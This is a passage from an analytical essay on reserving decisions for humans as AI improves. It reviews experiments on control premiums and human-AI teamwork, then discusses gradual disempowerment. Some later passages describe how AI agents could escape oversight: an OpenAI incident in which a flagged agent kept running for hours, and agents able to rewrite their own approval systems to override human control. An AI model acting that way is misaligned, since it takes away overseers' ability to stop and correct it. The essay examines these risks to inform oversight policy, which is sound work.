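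People still preferred being able to modify forecasts when the changes they could make were severely limited. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result, not as much as possible. If they had mainly wanted to correct the mistakes of an algorithm they distrusted, they should have cared a lot about how much they could change. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* similarly suggests that people in this experiment and the ones on delegation wanted to share in the authorship of an outcome.

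Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecasts people chose, not how much they would pay for control, but their result suggests that keeping a little control can cost little. Suppose the librarian would earn a bonus of 10 euros with the AI's attendance forecasts and 8 euros with her own. Rejecting the AI's forecasts would cost her 2 euros. If she used them but adjusted each one slightly, she might lose only 20 cents and still feel that the forecasts were partly hers.

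This supports reserving a small set of decisions for humans, since people may accept AI elsewhere without having authority over everything. However, the AI still determines most of the result, so staff who make small adjustments could feel in control while deciding almost nothing, as with the noise button that most people never pressed.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, but that this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. That fits with self-reliance, since someone may trust an AI more than a colleague and still want to make the decision herself.

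The Zurich method could measure the premium with a real AI. The librarian would see how often the AI's past events filled the hall, then state the lowest success rate at which she would let it choose the next one. The researchers would turn her answer into lotteries and later ask her to price them, without mentioning events or AI. Other librarians would do the same for a human colleague with an identical record. If the premiums were higher with the AI, people would be giving up more to keep a decision from a machine than from a colleague. The researchers would need to repeat the test periodically, because people may become more or less willing to hand over decisions as they get used to AI.

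### Does paying for control mean it makes people happier?

The amount people pay to keep control can differ from how much better off it makes them. The control premium therefore may not equal the benefit to weigh against the efficiency loss, even though both are amounts of money.

People who keep a decision may give up more than they realize because they are overconfident. Suppose the librarian gets a 100-euro bonus whenever an event fills the hall, whoever chose it. She believes her own events have a 60% chance and the AI's have 65%, but she keeps the decision, knowingly giving up 5 euros of expected bonus. If her events really have only a 45% chance, she gives up 20 euros. Her control premium is still 5 euros, and the other 15 come from her overconfidence. A manager who knew only the true success rates would think she valued keeping the decision at 20 euros.

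Such mistakes can be large. In the working-paper version of the betting experiment, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) compared participants with people who had accurate beliefs and cared only about money. The control premium had to account for only 34% of participants' extra betting on themselves, and overconfidence explained at least some of the rest. The control premium and overconfidence are harder to separate outside the laboratory. Bartling and colleagues cite research by Hamilton showing that entrepreneurs in effect give up earnings to be self-employed. They may love being their own boss, but they may also have expected their businesses to do better.

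Distrust can have a similar effect. A librarian who suspects that the AI favours performers who pay its vendor has a good reason to keep the decision, even if she doesn't enjoy making it. Keeping it may spare her some worry, but so would an independent check of the AI's recommendations. If she was no longer willing to give up anything to keep the decision after the AI passed such a check, she had been keeping it to protect against bad results.

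An economist might argue that, once we have ruled out mistakes and distrust, a librarian who keeps a decision knowing what she gives up for it is the best judge of what is good for her. This argument is reasonable for familiar choices, where people can learn from experience. It is weaker for someone who has never worked without the decision and has to guess how she would feel. People can guess badly, as they did in the earlier experiment where they expected to prefer choosing even when all the options were unattractive.

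In the Cologne teams, the premium was highest where somebody felt excluded or had given up, so the people who sacrificed most to keep decisions were not the happiest making them. This doesn't show that keeping the decisions made them unhappy, because the researchers asked about these feelings only afterwards and did not set out to test the effect by varying who kept the decisions.

Even an accurate premium measures only what people give up from their own earnings, while the cost of a reserved decision usually falls on someone else. Suppose 300 euros of the librarian's monthly pay is for planning events. A premium of 7.1% would be about 21 euros, and one of 16.7% about 50. Reserving the events programme costs the library 550 euros a month, including overtime. If her premium were anywhere near 21 or 50 euros, it wouldn't justify reserving the decision by itself. The library would need other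 reasons, such as the decision's benefit to her health or motivation, or its value to the members.

A large employer could test whether people who put a higher price on keeping a decision also benefit more from keeping it. It could ask each volunteer for the smallest monthly bonus she would accept to hand a particular decision to an AI for three months, then draw a bonus at random. If the bonus was at least as high as her price, she would receive it and give up the decision; otherwise she would keep the decision. Among people who stated the same price, chance would determine who kept the decision, so the employer could compare their well-being after three months, allowing for the effect of the bonus itself. If those who asked for 200 euros gained no more from keeping the decision than those who asked for 20, the price people put on control would be a poor guide to how much it improves their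 lives.

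## What happens when performance and satisfaction are measured together?

How much people value keeping a decision doesn't show how much worse the work gets when they keep it, or how they feel afterwards. In four experiments, people worked with an AI or a robot, and researchers measured both the results of the work and people's opinion of the arrangement. In a fifth study, people weighed accuracy against a worker's enjoyment in hypothetical cases. None of the five studies reserved a whole domain of decisions for people, so they are only evidence about related arrangements.

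### What is a worker's enjoyment worth?

In 1973 Herbert Simon asked whether organisations should sacrifice some efficiency to make work more rewarding. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, put a version of his question to 800 Americans. Each participant played a manager who assigned a series of special projects to either an AI or a human worker. For each project, participants saw the difference in expected accuracy between the worker and the AI, and a rating from −100 to 100 of how much more or less the worker would enjoy the project than her usual work. For 600 participants, each project also had low, medium or high stakes for the organisation.

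A manager could always pick whoever is more accurate, or look only at the worker's enjoyment, or weigh the two. To find out what people did, the researchers fitted this model to their choices:

chance of choosing the human = σ(*k* + *w*₁ × accuracy difference + *w*₂ × enjoyment)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *k* accounts for any general preference for the human or the AI. Dividing *w*₁ by *w*₂ gives an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy. This rate would be infinite for a manager who ignored enjoyment and 1 for a manager who weighed the two equally.

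| Stakes of the project | Exchange rate | Enjoyment that offsets a 10-point gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.46 | 35 points |
| Low | 2.96 | 30 points |
| Medium | 4.03 | 40 points |
| High | 6.11 | 61 points |

People were therefore willing to give up some accuracy for the worker's sake, though only about half as much when the stakes were high as when they were low. When the stakes were not stated, they cared more about sparing her a project she would dislike (an exchange rate of 3.01) than about giving her one she would like (4.05). An organisation with these preferences would be quicker to relieve people of unpleasant work than to leave them the work they enjoy.

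Nobody did these projects, so the experiment measured neither performance nor satisfaction. It shows what trade-off people think is acceptable when somebody else does the work and an imaginary employer bears the loss. Collins and colleagues also told participants that the accuracy figures already allowed for any effect of enjoyment on effort. This made the choices easier to interpret, but it removed one of the main reasons to hope that giving people enjoyable work might reduce accuracy only a little. The worker also had no authority, since the manager decided whether she got the project.

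The exact exchange rate means little outside the experiment, because a point of enjoyment has no fixed size. Accuracy differed by at most 35 points, while enjoyment went up to 100 in either direction. Someone who treated the largest values they saw on the two scales as equally important would have an exchange rate of 100/35, or about 2.9, close to what the researchers found. People can't have been doing only this, because their exchange rate rose with the stakes, and how it rose is probably more informative than the rate itself.

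Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models. All the models gave more weight to accuracy as the stakes rose, but most shifted much further than people did. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 gave more weight to enjoyment than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave more weight to accuracy than people did, and for five, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy. An employer that lets an AI assign work therefore also delegates the judgment of how much its staff's enjoyment matters, and the result depends on which model it uses.

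Most participants said afterwards that they wouldn't want an AI's help with these choices. Those who gave a reason mainly said the choices were simple or that they should make them on their own. The researchers used language models to sort these answers and call the results suggestive.

### A robot that does the planning

For *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had each of 24 participants work with a wheeled robot and a human assistant, played by a researcher, to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit involved two jobs, fetching and inspecting it and then building it, which made 16 jobs in total. The robot could only fetch. The team shared two inspection stations and had to finish building each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

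Every participant worked under three arrangements, and the researchers varied the order:

- the participant assigned all the jobs
- the participant chose her own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant
- the robot assigned all the jobs

The robot always decided the order in which the team did them. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
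|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Both | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

The whole job took 63% longer when the participant assigned everything than when the robot did. Longer planning accounted for 285 of the extra 347 seconds, and carrying out a worse plan accounted for the other 62.

Sharing authority is the closest of the three arrangements to reserving decisions for humans, because the robot kept the participant's choice of jobs and planned around it. It took 122 seconds (22%) longer than leaving everything to the robot. Assembly accounted for 44 of those seconds, partly because the participant's choices limited how well the robot could use the other two workers. Participants planned only once under each arrangement, so they might have become faster with practice.

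Participants in the study by Gombolay and colleagues were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs, less willing when they shared the assigning with it, and least willing when they assigned all the jobs themselves. The researchers had expected people to be happiest when they shared the authority. One participant described planning for three workers as "a headache". Another disagreed, writing that there is "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

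This result is strong evidence against the idea that people always like having more authority. It is also evidence against the common compromise of giving staff a share of the planning in the hope of making them happier. Here, sharing the planning made the team slower and the participants less satisfied.

This result counts for much less against reserving the library's events programme for humans. The participants gave up authority over who did what, a rostering decision that the library also leaves to the AI. None of the arrangements gave them authority over what to build, because the Lego model was fixed in advance. Everyone also had the same fixed aim of finishing quickly, and planning software could find a nearly optimal way to do it, so there was no question of values to settle.

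The questionnaires mostly asked about the robot and the team, such as whether the robot was intelligent and the team worked well together. Someone can want to work with a capable robot again without having found her own part of the job more enjoyable. The participants were also students and young professionals who were not at risk of losing their livelihoods to a robot. As Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge, factory workers might feel differently.

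### Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

In a bargaining experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), people's preferences did not match their results. The researchers put 243 people into groups of three and gave them coloured chips to trade. Each player had her own private values for the colours, so a swap could leave both traders better off. The researchers scored each group by its total gain as a share of the largest possible, and players earned a bonus based on their own gains.

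Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't veto it. The same AI model powered all three. Players could ignore it on any turn and play by hand, so even the delegate acted only when a player chose to hand over a turn.

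Afterwards, players said which kind of help they would choose if they played again. The table compares their answers with the change in group scores relative to groups without AI.

| Kind of help | Players who would choose it | Change in group score |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15.2% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21.4% | |

Groups without AI scored 53.7 out of 100, so an 8.4-point gain would be substantial. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about preferences. The delegate's result is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for the three comparisons the researchers made (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment rather than from random assignment in this one.

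Zhu and colleagues think the adviser had so little effect on scores because people filtered its advice. People used it for only 55% of their offers and changed about 29% of the recommendations they asked for, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence, since only 30.5% of users changed an offer after hearing its comments.

The filter explains less of the gap than this suggests. The 158 accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help were worth 3.20 each on average, and the delegate's 160 were worth 3.29. The bigger difference was in the offers people made by hand. In the adviser games, 157 of these led to trades, worth 2.68 each on average, while in the delegate games 186 did, worth 3.11 each. Multiplying the number of trades by their average value shows that handmade offers account for about 88% of the difference in total gains between the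 two kinds of game, and people can't have made those offers worse by watering down the adviser's recommendations.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good offers improved the bargaining for everyone. They also warn that better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand in the delegate games. Under either explanation, the results don't show that players lose much by making the final decision on the AI's offers.

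Another possible reason so few players wanted the delegate is that the researchers deliberately didn't tell them how well the AI bargained. Someone who doesn't know that a delegate can outperform her has good reason to check its moves, and players who trusted AI more at the start did use it more. Zhu and colleagues think a dislike of algorithms fits the results better, because people chose the kind of help that let them overrule a superior system. But if the players didn't know it was superior, they weren't knowingly giving up money for control, so their preference for the adviser is not a control premium.

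Some of the apparent disadvantage of keeping control may also have come from the AI's slow responses. The AI took over ten seconds to respond, and each player had only 60 seconds to make an offer. Players with the adviser or the coach therefore had less time to think about the response, while the delegate made the move for them.

A negotiator might also want more than a higher score. People tended to propose small, even swaps, which can build trust between those who will deal with each other again. That trust might be useful to the library and its suppliers, though it is of little use to strangers who trade for only nine turns.

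### Teammates that give way

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, compared five AI teammates that yielded to people in different ways. Their 287 participants played a computer game in which targets worth different numbers of points moved across a circular field. The person and the AI each chose targets to chase, and only one of them could catch any given target. Each participant played with two of the teammates and then said which one they preferred, once with at most five targets on the field at a time and once with at most 15.

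The table shows how often people chose each teammate over the other one they had played with.

| AI teammate | How it chose targets | Preferred when targets were scarce | Preferred when targets were plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Went for the most points, whatever the person was chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | The same, but left alone any target the person was chasing | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stayed in the half of the field away from the person | 49% | 68% |
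| Delay | Like Omit, but slowed down to the person's pace | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

Comparing Ignorant with Omit is most useful because the two AIs differed only in whether they respected the person's choice. After playing with both, 82% of people preferred Omit when targets were scarce, and 71% did when targets were plentiful. Respecting people's choices had almost no effect on the team's score. Omit caught less than Ignorant, but its human partners caught more, which roughly made up the difference.

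Omit works much like the rule against overriding and pre-empting a reserved decision. Once the person has picked a target, the AI leaves it to her and plans around it. But she has to claim her targets one at a time, whereas a librarian with a reserved domain knows in advance which decisions are hers. Divide is a little closer to a reserved domain, since the AI stays out of a whole area, although the area moves with the person. People liked Divide best of all when there were plenty of targets, and much less when there were few. Perhaps this is because, with few targets, the AI was often idle while good targets escaped from the person's half. If so, a firm boundary works better when there is enough work on both sides.

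Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution. Participants tended to prefer the teammate whose score was closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. Neither the AI's score nor the participant's own score predicted the participant's choice by itself.

Delay was designed to bring the two scores closer together, and when targets were scarce people scored more with it than with any other teammate. Yet 77% of those who had played with both Delay and Omit in those conditions preferred Omit, so people wanted more than an even contest. They seem to have liked an AI that respected their choices but otherwise did its best. Only about 29 people compared each pair of teammates, so the differences between Omit, Delay and the other considerate teammates are rough estimates.

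### When the AI chooses the person's cases

Hemmer and colleagues (2023) tested a form of case-by-case deferral in *Human-AI Collaboration: The Effect of AI Delegation on Human Task Performance and Task Satisfaction*. An AI handled some cases itself and passed selected ones to people. People performed better and were more satisfied with the task. Zhu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people can feel more capable when an AI gives them tasks that suit their skills.

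The people in this arrangement had no say in which cases they got, but they made the decisions on those cases. An AI that predicts well will send a person cases she can get right, so her share of correct answers can rise even if her skill stays the same. She may enjoy the work more because she keeps succeeding at it, which fits the need for competence in self-determination theory.

This is a reason to let an AI sort the library's disputes. Staff might be happier dealing only with the disputes they handle well. But someone who feels capable when the AI sends her ten cases she handles well may feel quite different if a better AI sends her none.

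### Is there a trade-off?

| Study | Who held authority | Over what | Effect on performance | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | An imaginary manager | Whether a person or an AI did each project | Not measured, but people accepted lower expected accuracy | Not measured |
| Gombolay and colleagues | The participant, the robot, or both | Who did which job | Best when the robot decided | Highest when the robot decided |
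| Zhu and colleagues | The player, who could hand a turn to the delegate | Offers and replies in a negotiation | Possibly best with the delegate | More players wanted the adviser |
| Mayer and colleagues | The person and the AI, each for their own moves | Which targets to chase | About the same whether or not the AI gave way (Omit and Ignorant) | Much higher when the AI gave way |
| Hemmer and colleagues | The AI over who got each case, the person over the cases she got | Sorting the cases, then deciding them | Rose | Rose |

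In the four experiments where people did the work, only the negotiators preferred an arrangement that seemed to perform worse, and the evidence for its worse performance is uncertain. With the Lego kits, the fastest arrangement was also the most popular. In the target game, people much preferred one of two teammates that performed equally well.

Performance and satisfaction trade off only when an organisation can't improve one without making the other worse. Many arrangements still have room to improve one without harming the other. If an AI teammate keeps taking the person's targets, its designers can make her happier without lowering the team's score. If a worker has to plan a schedule she hates, her employer can make her happier and save time. The library should look for improvements like these before deciding how many euros of efficiency to give up for staff satisfaction.

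The results also don't give a single rate at which people trade performance for satisfaction, because the experiments measured satisfaction differently. One measured willingness to work with a robot again, and two others measured the choice of a teammate or a kind of help. People may prefer an AI for reasons that have little to do with enjoying their own work, and none of these preferences shows that an arrangement improves well-being over months or years.

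### Why do the results differ?

People may care more about having authority over their work than about who assigns it. This explanation fits the experiments fairly well. The Lego builders gladly let a robot assign their jobs, and the people in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied when an AI selected their cases. But the negotiators wanted to make the final decision on their own offers, and the players in the target game disliked an AI that took what they were chasing. The explanation also fits the snowshoe experiment by Passalacqua and colleagues, where students reported less autonomy when an AI decided for them whether each shoe was faulty.

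The distinction is less clear in practice, because assigning work is itself somebody's job. Some participants who played managers in Collins and colleagues' study thought they should assign work without an AI. A head librarian who takes pride in knowing who works well together may feel the same way about the rosters as the events librarian does about the programme. The experiments also differed in many ways besides the kind of authority, so a direct test would have to vary both kinds within the same job. For example, either the AI or the staff could decide who runs each event, and either could decide what the event will be. If the explanation is right, losing the choice of event should upset staff more than losing the choice of who runs it.

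How interesting the decisions were may matter just as much. Assigning 16 jobs to three workers meant comparing lists of times on paper, while chasing targets was a game. When there were plenty of targets, people's ratings of how fun a teammate was to play with predicted their choices better than any of their other ratings. The Lego builders also had little to gain from choosing their own jobs if they didn't mind which ones they did. Gombolay and colleagues asked a second group of participants, who on average had no clear preference between fetching and building. One builder in the first group liked choosing her own jobs because she found some more fun. This suggests asking staff which decisions they find interesting before reserving any for their benefit.

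Another possibility is that people hand over decisions when they can see that the AI is good at them. The Lego builders could see the robot plan in 30 seconds what had taken them five minutes. The negotiators had no such evidence, and their AI's advantage was hard to notice because all-AI groups scored 59.5, only about six points more than groups of people.

But two results suggest that competence doesn't fully explain people's preferences. In the target game, people's ratings of a teammate's competence did not predict which teammate they preferred. When targets were scarce, they rated Ignorant about as competent as Divide and Delay, yet Ignorant was by far the least popular.

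The other result comes from the second group of Lego builders, who worked with a human co-leader instead of the robot. This person pretended to plan the work with pen and paper, but the same software produced the plans. Who did the planning clearly affected the answers to nine of the 21 questions asked after each round when the co-leader was a robot, but only two when it was a human. With the human, participants' willingness to work with the co-leader again no longer clearly depended on who did the planning. If people had wanted only a good plan, they should have been just as keen to leave the planning to the human as to the robot.

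Gombolay and colleagues had expected such a difference. People already assume that a human colleague can think, so they learn little about him when he is allowed to plan. A robot that can only fetch boxes seems much more useful once it can also plan. The builders may therefore have been expressing a higher opinion of the robot as much as a wish to give up authority. That effect could fade once people assume that machines can plan.

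All the sessions were short. The Lego builders took part for 90 minutes, the negotiators for about an hour, and each round of the target game lasted three minutes. This can't explain why the results differ, but it limits what we can learn from any of the studies about a job. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents. Most dealt with assigning roles and coordinating work, and few looked at how teams develop over the long term.

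The results could change in either direction over time. The Lego teams took an average of 585 seconds to assemble the model in their first round and 519 in their third. If people also got faster at planning, keeping that decision would reduce performance less than the experiment suggests, and they might stop finding it burdensome. After hundreds of kits, they might also tire of the building and find planning the only interesting part of the job.

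## Will reserved decisions last, and still matter, as AI improves?

A library that reserves decisions about its events programme for people has to live with that choice for years, unlike the participants in a short experiment. As the AI improves and other organisations drop their human steps, the library might give up the reserved decisions under pressure, or keep them and find that they no longer matter much.

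### How competition wears down a human step

A town library has no rivals, so it can keep losing 550 euros a month on events as long as the town will pay. A firm has less freedom to accept such losses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms with strict human oversight would fall behind firms that give AI more control, perhaps until they could no longer compete.

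How quickly this happens depends on whether the loss compounds. A ticket agency that pays staff to settle complaints has slightly higher costs every year, and it can survive if its customers will pay slightly more. If the human step instead slows the firm's growth, the gap widens every year. Suppose two firms start out the same size, and the one that leaves everything to AI becomes *r* times larger relative to the other each year. After *t* years, the firm that reserves decisions for people has this share of their combined business:

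share = 1 / (1 + *r*ᵗ)

| Rival's extra growth each year | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 40% |
| 10% | 28% | 13% |
| 30% | 7% | 0.5% |

Neither firm changes its rules in this example. People's share of the decisions shrinks because business moves from the first firm to the second, so an inspector visiting the first firm would find its reserved domains intact.

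Delays are especially likely to compound at AI companies, because each model helps to build the next. A week's wait for a human decision can delay everything that follows, and by Amdahl's law such waits take up a larger share of the total time as the AI speeds up. Pistillo and colleagues quote companies that expect that an early advantage could grow into a durable lead.

The law adds to the cost of having a human carry out a step. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. These requirements raise the cost of human time (*c* in the loss formula), but the higher cost is not evidence that the AI decides better. A government could narrow the gap by taxing AI revenues and subsidising human participation, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

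Each delegation also makes the next one easier, because staff lose skills and come to depend on information that the AI has prepared. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers stop training people for work they expect to automate. Suppose it costs the library 3,000 euros to train an employee to settle disputes, and the training is worth 600 euros a year. If she will settle disputes for ten years, the library gets back 6,000 euros. If it expects the AI to take over in three years, it expects to get back only 1,800 euros, so it doesn't train her. Three years later nobody on the staff can handle a difficult dispute, and the AI takes over as forecast. The training would have been worth paying for if the library had made a binding promise to keep disputes with people, which case-by-case deferral doesn't provide.

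Laws can relieve competitive pressure by binding every firm in a country. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms have more reason to evade such a law the more value it sacrifices, and that countries without it may outcompete those with it. They therefore expect mandatory human oversight to be mostly a stopgap, though perhaps an important one. This seems too pessimistic for local services. A delivery platform in Lyon won't lose riders or customers to one in Shenzhen if French law requires a human to decide whether to suspend a rider's account. Their view is more plausible for industries that sell worldwide and change quickly.

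### What AI companies still keep for people

According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic says that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy), and means that AI agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. Anthropic also reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

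The 26% is therefore a share of work done under supervision, not a share of decisions handed over. Pistillo and colleagues blur this difference in their summary, where they infer from the figure that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and decisions to release models. Later they say that people still make the consequential decisions. The figure does matter for control, since someone who gives only a general request no longer makes the smaller choices along the way. A company-wide average can also hide a line of research in which AI leads every task.

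Pistillo and colleagues divide the remaining human decisions into two kinds. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run. Authorization means approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents. People are losing direction-setting first. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people did little besides set the overall direction. Authorization remains with senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. Human authorization is probably easier to keep because it causes less delay, since companies release models far less often than researchers choose experiments, which they do every day.

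These decisions are in human hands by custom. A company that delegated one tomorrow might break no rule, and outsiders might not find out. Pistillo and colleagues, writing in November 2026, want the US government to develop a standard under which companies disclose three things:

- which decisions they will not delegate to AI
- how they make sure that the people responsible form their own judgment
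- any case in which an AI agent made one of these decisions anyway

The proposal requires companies to disclose their limits, and a company could presumably comply by reporting that it has none. But if a company did list limits, a government could compare the list with the next year's, so the company couldn't quietly drop one. The reports of breaches would catch an agent that started a training run without approval, but probably not one that left people only one model ready to release, since a person would still have approved the release.

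Companies have committed to little so far. Pistillo and colleagues say it remains unclear which decisions leading companies would keep for people no matter how capable AI became. The closest they describe to a commitment is that Anthropic is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", though it has not said which. Even if Anthropic adopts this, people would review those decisions, but the decisions would not be reserved for them.

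Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies might reserve decisions to shut down AI agents or training runs for people. This could make things more dangerous, because if only people may stop a run, a misbehaving agent can keep working while they decide. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company could let an automatic system pause the run and reserve the decision to restart it for people. Pistillo and colleagues would count the automatic pause as a further handoff to AI, but an unnecessary pause is usually easier to undo than whatever a misbehaving agent does in the meantime.

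A list of reserved decisions also depends on the software that enforces it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe how control passes from people to AI agents in steps. At first the system chooses only when to perform a function, then also how, and later which functions to perform from a set that people have provided. At the highest level it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building agents that can do this beyond predefined constraints, because such agents could override human control. Their argument rests on a review of research and product descriptions, and they don't measure the risk. Still, it shows why a written rule isn't enough, since an agent that can rewrite the approval system can ignore the list.

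### When influence moves elsewhere

The main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people might lose most of their influence even if companies and governments adopt lists of reserved decisions and keep to them, because so much of that influence never came from making particular decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People help bring this about deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Firms need workers and customers, while states need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Even harmful ideas have needed living people to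 spread them, which has limited the harm they could do.

If AI does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the income, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits may come to resemble governments funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and are less responsive to them. All of this could happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying anyone, as long as firms, officials and consumers keep choosing whatever works best for them at the time.

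Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy system to correct a failing one only moves the problem. If the state shared out the profits from AI, for instance, people who once supported the state through their taxes would depend on it for their income, just when it needed them less. They think the loss of influence could be permanent, and could even lead to human extinction. That outcome would require many things to go wrong in several systems at once, and they don't estimate how likely it is.

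A reserved list protects only the first kind of influence, which people exercise on purpose, and only in the domains the list names. It can't make others need them. The events librarian might still choose all ten events a month in 2040, while most of the town spends its evenings with entertainment an AI makes for each viewer. Nobody would have overruled her, but her decisions would shape much less of the town's cultural life. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within the states around them.

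Which decisions are on the list therefore matters more than how many. Authority over taxes on AI profits, unlike authority over ten events, becomes more important as the AI economy grows. Reserving decisions about who may own assets, how to spend public money and who may change the list would let people regain lost influence. But even these decisions work only while somebody will enforce them against firms and officials who would gain by ignoring them. A reserved list can be part of an answer to Kulveit and colleagues, provided it covers decisions about the wider systems.

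Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out resistance. As he reads them, technology drives events, every feedback worsens the loss of influence, and nobody organises effectively against it. He expects people's beliefs about AI to matter as well as its actual effects, just as depositors who believe a bank is failing can make it fail. By "social singularity" he means a social upheaval that expectations of very powerful AI might set off before that AI exists.

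Some resistance is already visible in the European and Californian laws on automated dismissal. Jedlička identifies ways societies might change course, but he doesn't show that these would be strong enough, and he uses his historical comparisons mainly as illustrations. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but argue that their means of resistance would weaken too, since a strike works only against an employer who needs the strikers. Beliefs can also speed up the process, as when the library stopped training staff because it expected the AI to replace them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about leverage, people who want a decision reserved for humans should secure that while employers and governments still need them.

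### Is a reserved domain only a playground?

Suppose people keep their reserved decisions, but the AI would choose better in every domain, by standards they accept. The events librarian spends a week on a programme that everyone knows the AI could have improved in a second. A critic might say that her domain just keeps her busy while the AI takes care of anything important.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this objection in his essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). The essay is about the Culture, a rich society in Iain M. Banks's novels, held together by superintelligent machines called Minds. Its people have everything they want except a way to avoid feeling useless, so they take part in projects to help less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do this work better and faster. He thinks giving people "cute little roles that any Mind could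 do better in a flash" would not give their lives meaning. A forum post, *the culture novels as a dystopia*, likewise calls the work of the Culture's human agents a sham.

The objection is strongest when somebody else needs the result. A drowning man wants the best rescuer, regardless of who would benefit from the experience of saving him. A library member who faces a ban shouldn't get a worse decision so that the staff can feel useful. The objection is weaker when people are deciding how to live their own lives. Yudkowsky himself wants people to shape their own destiny. He would either keep superintelligences out of the areas where people act or create people with different emotions, who wouldn't mind their presence. Reserving decisions is a milder version of the first remedy, because it keeps the AI from making certain decisions but lets it do other work alongside people.

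### When help makes a choice pointless

An AI can also make a choice pointless without taking it away. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that predicts someone will earn $999,750 and gives her $250 to bring her total to $1 million. She seems to have earned nearly all the money herself. But if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million. He compares this with an AI that gives her $1 million whatever she does.

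| What the AI does | Her total if she works | Her total if she doesn't | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tops her up to 1,000,000 dollars | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Gives her 1,000,000 dollars regardless | 1,999,750 | 1,000,000 | 999,750 |

The second AI gives her 4,000 times as much, but it leaves more of her future up to her.

The library's rule against overriding and pre-empting the librarian doesn't stop the AI from making her choices irrelevant to attendance. Suppose a well-chosen event draws 60 people and a poor one draws 20. If the AI gives every poor event enough extra publicity to draw 60, it has done what she asked and left her choices in place, but attendance no longer depends on them. The library could instead tell the AI to give every event the same publicity. If this adds 10 people to each event, good events draw 70 and poor ones 30. When half her choices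 are poor, average attendance is 50 instead of 60, so letting her choices affect attendance means an average of 10 fewer visitors per event.

Yudkowsky recommends help of this steady kind. He suggests that a powerful AI might improve the rules of the world and then leave people to work within them, so long as the rules were stable and simple enough to understand. He compares this to courts following precedent, which lets people predict the law and plan around it. He appeals to what readers would want and gives no evidence that people would be happier. His proposal is also seriously difficult to defend when the results are grave, because few people would want an AI to let a patient die so that her doctor's choices still had consequences.

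### What a better chooser can't supply

One reply to the playground objection is that some choices are good partly because a particular person made them. An AI might write a more graceful apology than a husband could, or find a present his wife would like more. She might still prefer his clumsy apology and second-best present because they show that he thought about her. A banned member who wants a person to hear his case may also value this for more than the quality of the decision, though we would have to ask him.

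This reply applies only to decisions that a person really makes. If the husband signs whatever the AI writes, he has not apologized to his wife, however graceful the letter is. The value of having a person decide is also limited, since most patients would presumably prefer a correct diagnosis from a machine to a wrong one from a doctor who cared about them.

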